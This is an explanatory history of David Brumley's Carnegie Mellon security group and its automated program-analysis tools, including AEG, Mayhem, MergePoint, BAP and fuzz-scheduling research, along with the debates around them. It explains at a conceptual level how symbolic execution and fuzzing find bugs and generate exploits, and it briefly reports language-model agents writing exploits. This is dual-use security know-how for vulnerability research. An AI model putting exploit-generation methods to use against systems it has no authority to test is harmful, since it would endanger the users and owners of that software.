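# David Brumley's students and their influence on automated program analysis

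## The research group and the problem it worked on

David Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on software security. He earned his doctorate there in 2008 under the security researcher Dawn Song, joined the faculty the same year, and built a research group focused on finding which bugs in a program an attacker could use.

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, set the question as a task for a machine: take a program, find its vulnerabilities, and write exploits for them, with no human help. A vulnerability is a bug that matters for security. An exploit is an input that turns the bug to the attacker's ends, for instance by making the program run code that the attacker supplied. A crash alone leaves it open whether the bug is dangerous, and a working exploit settles the matter. (Failure to build one settles much less, since the tool may simply have missed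 it.)

One argument for automation was the number of bugs. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues noted in *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014) that Ubuntu Linux's bug database listed more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013. Developers cannot fix them all at once, and they would like to fix the exploitable ones before attackers find them.

Speed was the other part of the problem. A 2008 paper by Brumley, Song and others had shown that security patches can help attackers. A patch often adds a check, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the check, and compute an input that fails it. *Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation* (Brumley, 2011) illustrated this with a program that reads a 32-bit number, adds 2 if the number is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. Near the top of the range the sum wraps round, so an input of 2³² − 2 leads to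 a request for zero bytes. The patch checks that the sum is larger than the input, and only three of the 4.3 billion possible inputs fail. On five real patches the method took between 29 and 456 seconds, while users may wait hours or days for an update. But it needed a patch, so somebody had to know about the bug already, and it produced inputs that failed the new check without necessarily taking control of the program. At Carnegie Mellon the group tried to work without a patch and to produce inputs that did take control.

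### Four methods and one small program

Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number *s*, computes *x* = 3*s* + 1, and crashes if *x* equals 3,001. Only *s* = 1,000 crashes it.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. If a program crashes only on one particular 32-bit number, a fuzzer that picks numbers at random has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of triggering the crash on each try. At a thousand runs a second, the average wait is about fifty days, and after 4.3 billion tries there is still a 37% chance that the fuzzer has missed the crash. If the crash also requires one particular value of a second 32-bit number, the average wait rises above 500 million years. Practical fuzzers do better by altering a valid input file, called a seed, but this helps only when the crashing input resembles a valid one.

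Symbolic execution runs the program with an unknown, *s*, in place of a number. After the first step, *x* holds the expression 3*s* + 1. The test could go either way, so the engine follows both branches and records the condition for each. This produces a path formula, which an input must satisfy for the program to follow that path. For the crash, the formula is 3*s* + 1 = 3,001. An SMT solver, a tool that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist, immediately returns *s* = 1,000. Requiring a second number adds another equation to the formula.

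Solvers also find inputs that people overlook. In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010) used a very similar example, in which the program fails when (2*s* + 1) − 5 = 14, and counted a single failing input out of 2³². The input 9 does fail, but so does 2³¹ + 9, because 32-bit arithmetic wraps round and doubling either number gives 18.

Taint analysis tracks which values in a running program depend on outside input. In the small program, it marks *s*, then *x* because the program computed it from *s*, which shows that outside input decides the test. It cannot identify 1,000 as the fatal value. A symbolic engine can use taint analysis to find the parts of a run that input cannot influence and leave those to ordinary execution.

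All this assumes that the analyst can see the formula 3*s* + 1. Commercial software usually comes as a binary, the machine code that the processor runs, with no variable names or types. Binary analysis works directly from that code. It can cover more software than source analysis, and it examines the instructions that will run, but machine code is much messier to work with than source code.

The example makes symbolic execution look better than it is. A program with *n* branches in a row can have 2ⁿ paths, and a loop that depends on input may have an unlimited number. Ordinary execution is also far faster per run. MIT Technology Review's *A Collection of Articles* describes Mayhem, a system that came out of the group's work, as a combination of the two, using fuzzing for fast search and symbolic execution for slower, closer analysis.

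### The people

The evidence that Brumley was the adviser is strongest for Thanassis Avgerinos and Sang Kil Cha. The university's record of the thesis by Avgerinos (2014), *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs*, lists Brumley as adviser, as does Cha's curriculum vitae (2023). Cha earned a master's degree in the same department before starting the doctorate.

There is weaker evidence that Edward Schwartz and Jiyong Jang were Brumley's students. The *David Brumley* page on Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists both as his graduate students. The web page for Schwartz's thesis, *Abstraction Recovery for Scalable Static Binary Analysis* (Schwartz, 2014), confirms his Carnegie Mellon doctorate but doesn't list an adviser. The record for Tiffany Bao's thesis, *Autonomous Computer Security Game* (Bao, 2018), doesn't list one either, but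 the thesis shows Bao's connection with the group by using Mayhem as one of its case studies.

Maverick Woo was not a student of Brumley's. According to *Maverick Woo*, a profile on the conference site Researchr, Woo finished a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 2009 and joined CyLab, the university's security institute, in 2011. It is less clear whether Alexandre Rebert was a student of Brumley's. Rebert appears as a co-author from 2012, and MIT Technology Review traces the company ForAllSecure to Rebert's research at Carnegie Mellon, but neither that article nor Google Research's *Alex Rebert* mentions a degree, so the evidence only supports calling Rebert a researcher.

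| Person | Role at Carnegie Mellon | Years | Thesis there | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanassis Avgerinos | Doctoral student of Brumley | 2009–2014 | *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs* | Assistant professor, University of Athens |
| Sang Kil Cha | Master's student, then doctoral student of Brumley | 2008–2009, 2010–2015 | *Towards Resource-Aware Security Testing of Software* | Associate professor and director of the Cyber Security Research Center, KAIST, South Korea |
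| Edward Schwartz | Doctoral student; Brumley's according to Academic Tree | Until 2014 | *Abstraction Recovery for Scalable Static Binary Analysis* | – |
| Jiyong Jang | Graduate student; Brumley's according to Academic Tree | Until 2013 | – | – |
| Tiffany Bao | Doctoral student, adviser not named | Until 2018 | *Autonomous Computer Security Game* | Co-director of the SEFCOM security laboratory, Arizona State University |
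| Maverick Woo | Research staff | From 2011 | – | Systems scientist, CyLab |
| Alexandre Rebert | Researcher and co-author | Papers from 2012 | – | Senior staff engineer leading memory safety, Google |

The present post listed for Bao comes from InfoconDB's *Ruoyu Wang*, an undated biography of a colleague. Matthew Maurer and Brian Pak are borderline cases for the list. Maurer wrote a 2018 thesis on binary analysis, *Holmes*, in the same department, but its record names no adviser. Pak co-wrote a 2010 paper with Cha and Brumley, but that doesn't establish that Pak was Brumley's student.

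### One definition for two analyses

By 2010 many security tools used taint analysis or symbolic execution, and their makers mostly described the algorithms informally. Schwartz and colleagues complained that newcomers kept rediscovering the same limitations and tricks, so they defined both analyses over one very small language, SimpIL. It has assignments, memory reads and writes, jumps, conditional jumps, assertions, and an operation for fetching input. Every value is an unsigned 32-bit integer. A rule for each kind of statement specifies exactly how that statement changes the memory, the variables and the position in the program.

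The paper builds taint analysis on this by replacing each plain number *v* with a pair ⟨*v*, *t*⟩, where *t* records whether *v* derives from outside input. A policy specifies where taint enters, how it spreads and what the program may not do with tainted values. Under the policy that the paper treats as typical, input is tainted, constants are not, and the result of an operation on two values is tainted if either of them is. The program halts if it is about to jump to a tainted address. For example, in the program *x* := 2 × input; *y* := 5 + *x*; goto *y*, an input of 20 makes *x* 40 and *y* 45, both tainted, so the machine stops at the jump. This policy catches the classic attack in which input overwrites a function's return address, but only when the function returns, so it cannot prevent anything the program does between the overwrite and the return.

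Because its rules were exact, the paper could also show where a policy fails. If the program uses *x* to pick an entry from a table in memory and then jumps to the address stored there, the policy allows the jump because the entry itself is untainted, even though the attacker chose it. Tainting anything read from a tainted address would fix this, but it would raise a false alarm on almost every run of tcpdump, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic, which legitimately uses the first byte of a packet to choose a printing function. No policy of this kind can close another gap. If a program sets *y* to 1 only when *x* equals 1, then *y* reveals something about *x*, but a single run cannot show this because it executes only one branch.

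Symbolic execution needs a change of about the same size. A value may now be an expression containing unknowns, and the input operation returns a fresh unknown. The state gains a formula, Π, which the paper calls the "path predicate". It starts as "true". At a conditional jump with condition *e*, one copy of the engine continues with Π ∧ (*e* = 1) and the other with Π ∧ (*e* = 0).

The paper calls building such an engine "conceptually a very simple process" and then spends several pages on where it fails. A memory address may itself contain an unknown, so the engine cannot tell which cell it is reading. Loops are a bigger problem. If a program loops while 3ⁿ + 4ⁿ = 5ⁿ for an input *n*, only *n* = 2 satisfies the condition, but the engine does not detect this and can keep adding iterations indefinitely unless somebody sets a limit. Formulas also grow quickly. Three statements that each double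 *x* turn the unknown *s* into a sum of eight copies of *s*, though naming every intermediate result reduces this to three short equations.

Many of the remedies in the paper came from other groups. EXE and KLEE, symbolic execution engines by Cristian Cadar, Dawson Engler and colleagues, already stored solver results for reuse and split formulas into independent parts. CUTE, by Koushik Sen and colleagues, already used an ordinary run of the program to guide symbolic execution. The paper invented neither analysis and did not present either as new. In a critical review, Sharma, of the National University of Singapore, judged it a good survey of existing techniques, which seems about right. It has been very useful as a reference, with more than 1,000 citations according to Thanassis Avgerinos's personal page.

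### The Binary Analysis Platform

The group used SimpIL for explanation and built the Binary Analysis Platform (BAP) to analyze real machine code. BAP translates a binary's instructions into a simple intermediate language and runs its analyses on the translation.

*BAP* (Brumley, Jager and colleagues, 2011) uses three instructions for x86 processors, the family found in most personal computers, to show why machine code is hard to analyze. The first adds two registers, the second shifts the result left by a variable number of places, and the third jumps if the carry flag, a single bit inside the processor, is set. Translating the first instruction as "ebx = eax + ebx" omits the six flags that the addition also sets, including the one the jump depends on. If the shift is by zero places, the carry flag keeps the value that the addition gave it; otherwise it takes the last bit shifted out. BAP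 writes both cases as one ordinary expression. An analysis that reads the translation therefore needs no special knowledge of x86, and the core of BAP's symbolic executor came to only 250 lines.

Writing out every side effect produces a lot of clutter, since most flags never influence anything. BAP therefore deletes computations whose results no later instruction uses. In tests on GNU coreutils, the standard command-line programs of Linux, this and other simplifications made generating and solving formulas 4.5 times faster overall. They also let the solvers finish 81% of the formulas they had previously failed to solve. The textbook method for building formulas works backwards from a desired end state and can produce a formula whose size grows exponentially with the number of statements *n*. BAP included versions of this method that keep the size within the order of *n*². The group reported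 that it routinely solved formulas of hundreds of megabytes, covering hundreds of thousands of instructions.

BAP followed two earlier attempts, asm2c and Vine. Asm2c turned x86 code into C but left the processor's flags implicit, which made control flow hard to follow. Vine made the flags explicit, but its language grew over time, had no formal definition, and mishandled processors such as ARM that can change the byte order of memory while running. Defining BAP's language formally exposed several bugs in Vine. Brumley's students did not do all of the earlier work. Vine used Valgrind, an existing framework for examining running programs, for its rough first translation, and Vine's development continued at Berkeley in the BitBlaze project, where Song worked.

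Others were also translating machine code for analysis. *REIL*, by Dullien and Porst of the German company zynamics, presents a platform-independent intermediate language for finding vulnerabilities. Brumley and colleagues list CodeSurfer/x86, Jakstab, McVeto and Microsoft's Phoenix as platforms that work in the same general way. BAP's contribution was more in combining a formally defined language, ready-made connections to SMT solvers, and public source code. The group used it extensively to recover the types of variables from binaries, analyse malware and generate exploits.

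The 2011 version handled only parts of the x86 and ARM instruction sets and left out floating-point arithmetic. Users had to specify where the code began. No formal definition of x86 existed, so the group could not prove the translation correct and instead compared it with a real processor on random tests. Later versions, according to Carnegie Mellon University's own description of the software, also support 64-bit x86, PowerPC and MIPS, and an analysis written once for the intermediate language works on all of them.

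## Symbolic execution: from finding a bug to proving it exploitable

By 2011 several other groups had symbolic execution engines that worked on real programs. KLEE had generated tests that covered most of the code in the standard Unix utilities. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) reports that Microsoft's SAGE found one third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. S2E could follow a program into operating system code. Path explosion, the exponential growth in the number of paths as a program branches, was a problem for all of these engines.

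These engines looked for inputs that crashed a program or exercised more of its code. The Carnegie Mellon group also wanted inputs that would give an attacker control of the program. It built AEG, then Mayhem, then MergePoint, and each later system addressed a limitation of the one before it.

### AEG: two conditions on one input

In *AEG*, Avgerinos and colleagues defined an exploit as an input ε that satisfies two formulas at once:

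Πbug(ε) ∧ Πexploit(ε) = true

Πbug holds if the input sends the program down a path that breaks a safety rule, for instance by writing past the end of a buffer (a fixed-size block of memory). Πexploit holds if the program then runs code the attacker chose. An SMT solver looks for an input that satisfies both. If there is none, AEG treats the bug as unexploitable and continues searching.

Πexploit depends on details that source code does not contain. Copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer is an error in C, but a compiler will typically give the buffer 16 bytes, so the copy does no harm. AEG therefore looked for bugs in the source, where reasoning is easier, and then ran the compiled program on a bug-triggering input to get the actual memory layout. Finally, it ran the program on the input the solver produced and reported an exploit only if the attack worked.

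To limit path explosion, AEG added a precondition, a formula that every input it considers must satisfy. Suppose a program copies a 42-byte input into a 20-byte buffer and stops at the first zero byte. Because that byte could be anywhere, an ordinary engine splits at every step and ends up with 42 copies of itself. AEG can require in advance that no zero byte comes before the end, so that only one copy is needed for the whole loop. This precondition excludes only one value in 256 for each byte, which leaves about 85% of all 42-byte inputs, so the saving comes almost entirely from having fewer branches to follow.

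A precondition excludes no exploits if every exploit satisfies it. The group also accepted stricter preconditions. Requiring a valid image header, for example, speeds up the search but misses any exploit that relies on a malformed header.

AEG also ranked the remaining paths. KLEE and similar tools stopped at the first bug on a path, whereas AEG moved that path to the front of the queue, on the assumption that a programmer who had mishandled a buffer once may well have done so again. In the test program tipxd, a path with a harmless one-byte error led to an exploitable bug. AEG ran loops as many times as it could, because overflowing a 512-byte buffer takes more than 512 steps and many tools stopped after about three.

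The group tested AEG on 14 open-source projects and obtained 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unknown flaws. The average time was just under two minutes. Ten of the exploits needed no hints from a user. For five others, a user had to specify part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address, and the last one required a complete web request. The projects came from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results don't measure how often AEG would succeed on a randomly chosen program.

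KLEE found only one of the bugs that AEG found. AEG was built on KLEE, with about 5,000 lines added, so the comparison is a reasonable test of the additions. Path ranking alone was enough for four exploits, and preconditions on input length, which AEG derived automatically, produced six more. But KLEE was designed to maximize code coverage, and running one loop hundreds of times adds little coverage.

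AEG required source code and did not attempt to bypass two common defences. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) moves a program's memory to unpredictable locations, and data execution prevention (DEP) stops a program from running code in memory it can write to. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley built a separate system, Q, that adapted existing exploits to bypass both defences. Avgerinos and colleagues reported in their 2014 overview that Q worked for most Windows and Linux programs with at least 20 kilobytes of code at fixed addresses.

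### Objections from exploit writers

At least one exploit generator used a solver before AEG. In *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, Heelan (2009) described a master's dissertation whose system tracked input through a running binary and used a solver to find an input that would redirect the program. Heelan believed that it was the first to demonstrate exploit generation in this way. The AEG paper mentioned the dissertation in one sentence and misdated it to 2002. A year later, *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues from the same group, credited Heelan with the first technique for automatically turning a crashing input into an exploit. AEG added the search for the crashing input.

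The AEG paper circulated in late 2010, and Heelan attacked its claims about impact in *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit* (2010). The paper had claimed to refute the belief that untrained attackers would find it hard to discover and exploit new vulnerabilities. Heelan replied that AEG's bugs were of the kind that simple fuzzing finds, and that complete beginners in a training class learned to write such exploits in a couple of days. The AEG experiments did not compare the system with a fuzzer, so they cannot show whether simple fuzzing would have found the same bugs.

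The sharpest technical dispute was over the heap, the area from which a program requests memory as it runs. "AEG: Automatic Exploit Generation" called handling heap overflows "a straight-forward extension". Heelan had explained in 2009 why it would not be. A test generator needs only information from the path the program has just run. Exploiting a heap overflow usually requires arranging memory first, through operations that are not on that path, so solving the path formula cannot reveal them.

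Heelan was right about this. In 2014 Avgerinos and colleagues counted heap overflows on modern operating systems among the difficult open problems and described automatic exploit generation as "far from being solved". Heelan's later doctoral thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*, still called its subject "a largely open problem".

Other security researchers joined in on a mailing list thread called *Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*. Miller (2010) listed the heap, ASLR, DEP and the need for source code among AEG's gaps and found it hard to see any practical impact. Aitel (2010) criticized the way AEG overwrites a pointer that the program still needs, then restores the value recorded in an earlier run. If the pointer refers to heap memory, the right value may differ on the next run. The trick can still work with randomization switched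 off, the only setting that AEG claimed to handle. Aitel also quoted a reply in which the group found "no legitimate complaint about the research itself". That seems too strong given the heap problem. Vanegue (2010) understood Heelan's annoyance at some of the claims but considered the work high-quality formal research, which is probably the fairest verdict in the thread.

Agents built on language models later made the kind of target the critics had in mind more accessible. In early 2026 Heelan reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that agents using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had written over 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, with modern defences switched on. The agents read source code, used debuggers and proceeded by trial and error. As with AEG, a program then checked each exploit by running it. QuickJS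 is at least ten times simpler than the interpreters in major browsers, so the result does not show how well such agents would do against those.

### Mayhem: exploits from binaries

Mayhem (2012) removed the need for source code by translating machine code with BAP and executing the translation symbolically. Machine code has far more instructions than the compiler's intermediate code, which AEG used. For iwconfig, a Linux utility for wireless networks, the count rose from 10,876 to 394,876. Only 2,200 of the machine instructions depended on input. Mayhem found these with taint analysis and ran most of the others at normal speed. It still took 3.4 times as long as AEG on average when Cha and colleagues ran both on the same programs.

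Mayhem's main design problem was what to do with unfinished paths. An offline engine such as SAGE runs the program on one ordinary input, records the run, and then works through the recording symbolically. This takes little memory, but the engine has to restart the program for every new path, perhaps repeating millions of instructions. An online engine such as KLEE or S2E copies the program's state at each branch and follows both paths. This avoids repeating instructions, but memory eventually fills with unfinished paths.

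Mayhem starts online. When memory runs short, it picks a path, saves the path's formula and symbolic state to disk, and discards the rest of the program's state. To resume the path, it takes an input that satisfies the saved formula and runs the program normally on that input up to the point where the path stopped. This repeats the earlier instructions at close to ordinary speed, without redoing the slow symbolic work.

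Cha and colleagues reported that Mayhem ran 2 to 10 times faster than offline execution. The tenfold figure came from a one-hour run on a Windows program. On echo, a tiny Linux utility, purely online execution took 25 seconds and offline execution took 1,400. Much of that gap arose because Mayhem's instrumentation tool reused translated code, so the gap might be smaller in another implementation.

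Mayhem also had to handle memory addresses that depend on input. Suppose a program converts letters to lower case by looking up each character's code in a table of 256 entries. If the code is unknown, the engine cannot determine which entry the program reads. Many engines pick one possible value, which rules out every input with a different character, perhaps including all the exploits. Treating all memory as unknown avoids this but makes the formulas very slow to solve.

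Mayhem fixes the address of a memory write to a single value but tries to keep the address of a read symbolic. It uses the solver to find the lowest and highest addresses the read could reach and copies only the cells between them into the formula. It then looks for runs of cells whose values fit a straight line. In the lower-case table, codes 65 to 90 (the capital letters) go up by 32 and all others stay the same, so three lines can replace 256 entries. If a read could reach 1,024 cells or more, Mayhem fixes its address too.

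At first, finding the two bounds took about 54 solver queries per read. Better estimates and stored results reduced the total for one web server from 217,179 queries to 242.

The group tried Mayhem on 29 vulnerable programs, 22 for Linux and 7 for Windows, and it produced an exploit for every one. Two of the flaws were previously undocumented. Without the memory model, Mayhem failed on 12 of the programs, even after several hours.

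For 10 of the 29, however, the group gave Mayhem an input that was already known to crash the program. In those cases Mayhem proved that a known bug was exploitable, which is closer to what Heelan's system had done. When the group shortened the crashing inputs for six programs, removing a single character sometimes made Mayhem fail to find the bug within the time limit.

Avgerinos and colleagues described a test closer to how a developer might use the tool. They ran a short fuzzing script on 1,168 programs in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. In 13 minutes it produced 756 crashes, which they reduced to 52 distinct bugs. They checked these by hand and found that an attacker could take control through five. Mayhem generated exploits for four, each in under half a minute. It failed on the fifth because one unnecessary constraint overwhelmed the solver. The result tends to support Heelan's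 remark that a simple fuzzer can find such bugs, but it also shows that sorting them afterwards is useful, because a developer would know which four to fix first.

### Veritesting: many paths in one formula

Mayhem managed its unfinished paths better than earlier engines but still handled them one at a time. Avgerinos and colleagues illustrated the problem with a loop that reads 100 characters, adds 1 to a counter for each "B", and fails if the final count is 75. Each character either is or isn't a "B", so there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. An engine that chose a branch at random for each character would have about one chance in five million of reaching the bug.

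The order of the Bs makes no difference to the bug, so there is no need to keep the paths apart. Write *c*ᵢ for the counter after *i* characters, with *c*₀ = 0. The two branches at each step then merge into one expression:

*c*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ₋₁ + 1 if character *i* is "B", and *c*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A hundred such definitions together with the condition *c*₁₀₀ = 75 describe every path to the bug, and the solver only has to find one string with 75 Bs. MergePoint, which implemented this method, found the bug and covered all the paths in 47 seconds. None of KLEE, S2E, Mayhem, or Cloud9 (which could also merge states) found it within an hour.

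The group called the method veritesting. Avgerinos described it in the thesis as a trade-off in which the engine has fewer states to explore, but each formula expresses more and is usually harder to solve.

Merging only works where the engine can determine what the code will do. At a branch that depends on input, MergePoint maps the code ahead until it reaches the end of the function, a system call, or a jump whose destination it cannot determine. It unrolls each loop as many times as the loop ran on an actual input. It then merges all the paths within this region and resumes exploring separate states from each exit. It also treats further loop iterations as an exit, so it can still explore them later. If any step of the merging fails, MergePoint follows single paths until the next branch that depends on input.

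Earlier verification tools such as Saturn and Calysto had already merged paths, as Avgerinos and colleagues acknowledged, and members of the S2E team had published in 2012 a way to merge states during execution. Avgerinos and colleagues' new idea was to switch between merged and single-path execution depending on the code ahead.

Veritesting roughly doubled the number of bugs found in 1,023 Linux programs, from 76 to 148, though it missed 13 that single-path execution had caught. Average code coverage rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. Coverage improved on 446 programs and fell on 206, and the losses tended to come where the solver got stuck on large formulas. The gain also depended on storing each repeated expression only once. Without this, veritesting covered less code than single-path execution in five-minute tests (24.2% against 26.8%).

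### Counting bugs in Debian

The group then ran MergePoint on 33,248 Debian binaries, for less than 15 minutes per experiment, and reported 11,687 distinct bugs in 4,379 applications. In 224 cases, input had overwritten the address from which the program would continue, and the group confirmed working exploits for 152 of them. *Technical Perspective* (2016), a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, called the work a landmark.

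MergePoint reached the figure of 11,687 by grouping over two million recorded crashes by stack hash, a fingerprint of the chain of function calls active at the crash. One faulty function can crash through several chains and be counted several times, while two different faults can share a chain and be counted once. The paper contains an example of overcounting. MergePoint found two bugs in two GNU coreutils programs, and both came from a single nine-year-old mistake in Gnulib, a shared library that find, patch and tar also use. Debian's programs share a great deal of code, so the number of separate mistakes was probably well below 11,687, although nobody seems to have established how far below.

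The fixes are firmer evidence. Debian had accepted 162 when the group wrote the paper and 202 by the time of Avgerinos's thesis in August 2014. *Technical Perspective* gives 229. These numbers are small next to 11,687 partly because the group had reported only 1,043 crashes when the paper came out. Finding the right developer and disclosing possible vulnerabilities responsibly took most of the group's time. None of the reports came back as impossible to reproduce.

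Shortly after the group released its MergePoint reports, a researcher named Romano also announced bugs at this scale, in at least 30,000 binaries, after five minutes of symbolic execution on each. Romano did not publish the methods, so the results cannot be compared with MergePoint's.

### Speed on larger programs

Most of the programs in these experiments were small utilities. In *QSYM*, Yun, Lee and colleagues later argued that engines combining ordinary and symbolic execution failed to scale to complex real-world software, and that researchers had misjudged the reason, usually blaming path explosion and slow solvers. Yun and colleagues timed existing engines on single paths, with no branching and no solving, and found that KLEE was still around 3,000 times slower than normal execution. The binary analysis framework angr was more than 321,000 times slower on the one program tested.

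They blamed the translation of machine code into an intermediate language, which multiplies the number of instructions and leads engines to process code in whole blocks. In four widely used programs and libraries, only 30% of the instructions in the affected blocks needed symbolic execution. Saved states were also a problem because they leave out the operating system's data about a program, such as which files it has open. An engine has to emulate that part of the system, and angr emulated only 22 of Linux's 337 system calls.

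These timings are for other engines, but Mayhem had the same design features. It translated code through BAP, passed whole blocks to its symbolic engine, relied on saved states and imitated about 30 Linux system calls. MergePoint's timings also partly fit the diagnosis. In single-path mode, it spent only 19% of its time in the solver and nearly all the rest running and emulating code. With veritesting, the solver's share rose to 63%, so faster emulation alone would have helped less.

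QSYM dropped the intermediate language and the saved states. It also solved incomplete formulas, which produced some wrong inputs, and used a fuzzer to discard them. It found 13 new bugs in eight programs, including the video software ffmpeg. OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service running on hundreds of servers, had missed these bugs.

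## Fuzzing and the recovery of program structure

QSYM could pass its doubtful inputs to a fuzzer because a fuzzer tests each input at close to the program's normal speed. But a fuzzer still covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Someone with a thousand programs and a few rented machines has to choose which programs to run, on which files and for how long, without knowing which programs will crash. Starting in 2013, members of the Carnegie Mellon group studied how to make these choices so as to use computer time well.

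### Which program to fuzz next

*Scheduling Black-box Mutational Fuzzing* (2013), by Woo, Cha, Samantha Gottlieb and Brumley, deals with fuzzers whose only feedback is whether a program crashes. Such a fuzzer picks a fixed share of a seed's bits at random and flips each with probability one half. At a share of 0.04%, it picks 320 bits of a 100-kilobyte file and flips about 160. Given a list of program–seed pairs and a time limit, the scheduler divides the time into short periods and chooses one pair for each, to find as many different bugs as possible.

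This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must split money between trying new slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the best one so far. Standard solutions assume that a good machine stays good, but a program has a limited number of bugs, so a pair that has already yielded many may have few left.

Woo compared the search for bugs to collecting coupons from cereal boxes. If six kinds of coupon are equally common, a full set takes 14.7 boxes on average. But some bugs turn up far more often than others, and nobody knows the frequencies in advance. No scheduler can be best for every set of frequencies, so the group looked for rules that work on the programs people use.

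The method relied partly on a statistical rule of thumb. If each run has probability *p* of producing something new, the chance that *n* runs produce nothing new is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 runs with nothing new, the chance for the next run is probably under 0.1%. Woo's version stretches the rule by counting every outcome seen so far as "nothing new", including bugs found in those same runs. If 100 runs had produced 100 different crashes, the formula would put the chance of another new one below 3%, when it is obviously high. Some of the scores the group tested compensate by multiplying by the number of bugs found.

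The scores also differ in whether they count runs or time. Suppose one pair yields four bugs in 10,000 runs that take one hour, and another yields six bugs in 10,000 runs that take three hours. The second finds more bugs per run, but the first finds twice as many per hour.

The group compared 26 scheduling algorithms by fuzzing 200 program-seed pairs for ten days each, a total of 48,000 CPU hours. Half the pairs combined FFmpeg with 100 seeds, and the other half each used a different file converter from Debian. A simulator could then replay the logs under any schedule without further fuzzing and compute the best schedule in hindsight.

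The best practical method picked pairs at random, with odds proportional to bugs found per unit of time, and ran each for the same length of time. It found 1.5 times as many bugs on average as the scheduler in the CERT Basic Fuzzing Framework (BFF), a fuzzer from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. BFF's scheduler counted bugs per run instead. The comparison fixed the share of altered bits, which BFF normally varies, so it measured the gain from scheduling and not the gain over BFF as people used it. The group also left out the time needed to sort crashes into bugs and assumed that no two pairs share a bug, which is doubtful for 100 seeds of a single program.

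In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) revisited fuzz scheduling using 1,000 programs and one standard PC. They found that a good schedule can matter about as much as a state-of-the-art fuzzer.

### Choosing and altering the seeds

A developer testing an image viewer could download 100,000 pictures, most of which would exercise the same code. *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing* (Rebert, Cha and colleagues, 2014) examines how to pick the ones worth fuzzing.

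One approach is to keep the smallest set of files that together run all the code the whole collection runs. Suppose file A runs blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a program; B runs 1, 2 and 5; C runs 3, 4 and 6; and D runs 2 and 5. B and C together cover all six blocks. Finding the smallest set is the set cover problem, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. The usual shortcut is to repeatedly take the file that adds the most new blocks. In this example, the shortcut takes A first and then needs two more files to reach blocks 5 and 6, so it keeps three files when two are enough.

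Xie, Zhang and colleagues explain in *RandSet* (2026) that, for *m* blocks, the shortcut's set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* times the smallest possible size. This limit is 2.45 times for six blocks and 9.8 times for 10,000. The shortcut does much better on real collections. In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (2021), Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues computed exact minimum sets for 21 target programs and found that the shortcut kept only five extra files on average.

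Herrera and colleagues credit Abdelnur and others with first treating seed selection as set cover. Rebert and colleagues added versions that account for file size or running time, and they tested six selection algorithms over more than 650 CPU days on rented Amazon machines. They found 240 bugs in eight applications and reported that the choice of algorithm can greatly increase the number of bugs found. Their bug counts have the same weakness as MergePoint's, because the group again used stack hashes to tell bugs apart.

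It is less clear which algorithm performed best. Rebert and colleagues warned that the selection method in Peach, an established fuzzer, might do no better than random choice. But according to Herrera and colleagues, the Peach method found the most bugs in Rebert's experiments, while plain set cover was best at shrinking the collection. Both can be true if the differences in bug counts were small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, a smaller collection doesn't necessarily find more bugs.

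The share of input bits that a fuzzer flips also affects how quickly it finds bugs. Suppose a crash requires flipping one particular bit and leaving 99 others alone, because they make up a header that the program checks. If the fuzzer flips each bit with probability 1%, about one attempt in 270 succeeds. At 10%, about one in 340,000 does. In *Program-Adaptive Mutational Fuzzing*, Cha, Woo and Brumley (2015) used symbolic analysis of a single run to find which input bits depend on one another, and computed a suitable share from those dependencies. The analysis is done before fuzzing starts, so it doesn't slow down individual runs. Across eight applications, their fuzzer found an average of 38.6% more bugs than three earlier fuzzers in the same fuzzing time.

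Cha's thesis, *Towards Resource-Aware Security Testing of Software*, which went online in 2018, brought this line of work together. It treated fuzzing as a choice of parameters that a program can optimize, and added a method for prioritizing the resulting bugs.

### AFL and coverage feedback

Michał Zalewski, working independently of Brumley's group, released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) in November 2013. AFL adds a little code to the program under test to record which jumps between blocks each run takes and roughly how often. If a run on an altered file records something new, AFL keeps that file as another seed.

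Suppose a program compares four bytes one at a time with required values and stops at the first mismatch. A fuzzer that detects only crashes must get all four right at once, a chance of one in 4.3 billion per attempt. A fuzzer with coverage feedback detects that the first correct byte leads to new code, so it saves that input and builds on it. If each attempt sets one of the four bytes to a random value, it needs about 4,096 attempts. The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, because there is no partial success to record. Hybrid fuzzers such as Driller handle that case by alternating between coverage-guided fuzzing and symbolic execution.

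Woo's scheduling results do not apply directly to AFL. They depend on the probabilities for each program-seed pair staying the same from run to run, but AFL changes its seeds as it goes. AFLFast, a later variant, therefore used a different mathematical model to decide how much effort to give each seed.

*Greybox Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter, describes AFL as the first demonstration that tools could automatically find vulnerabilities at a large scale in many security-critical real-world applications. That seems too generous, given what Microsoft's SAGE had already found in Windows 7. The chapter's claim that AFL made fuzzing popular is easier to accept.

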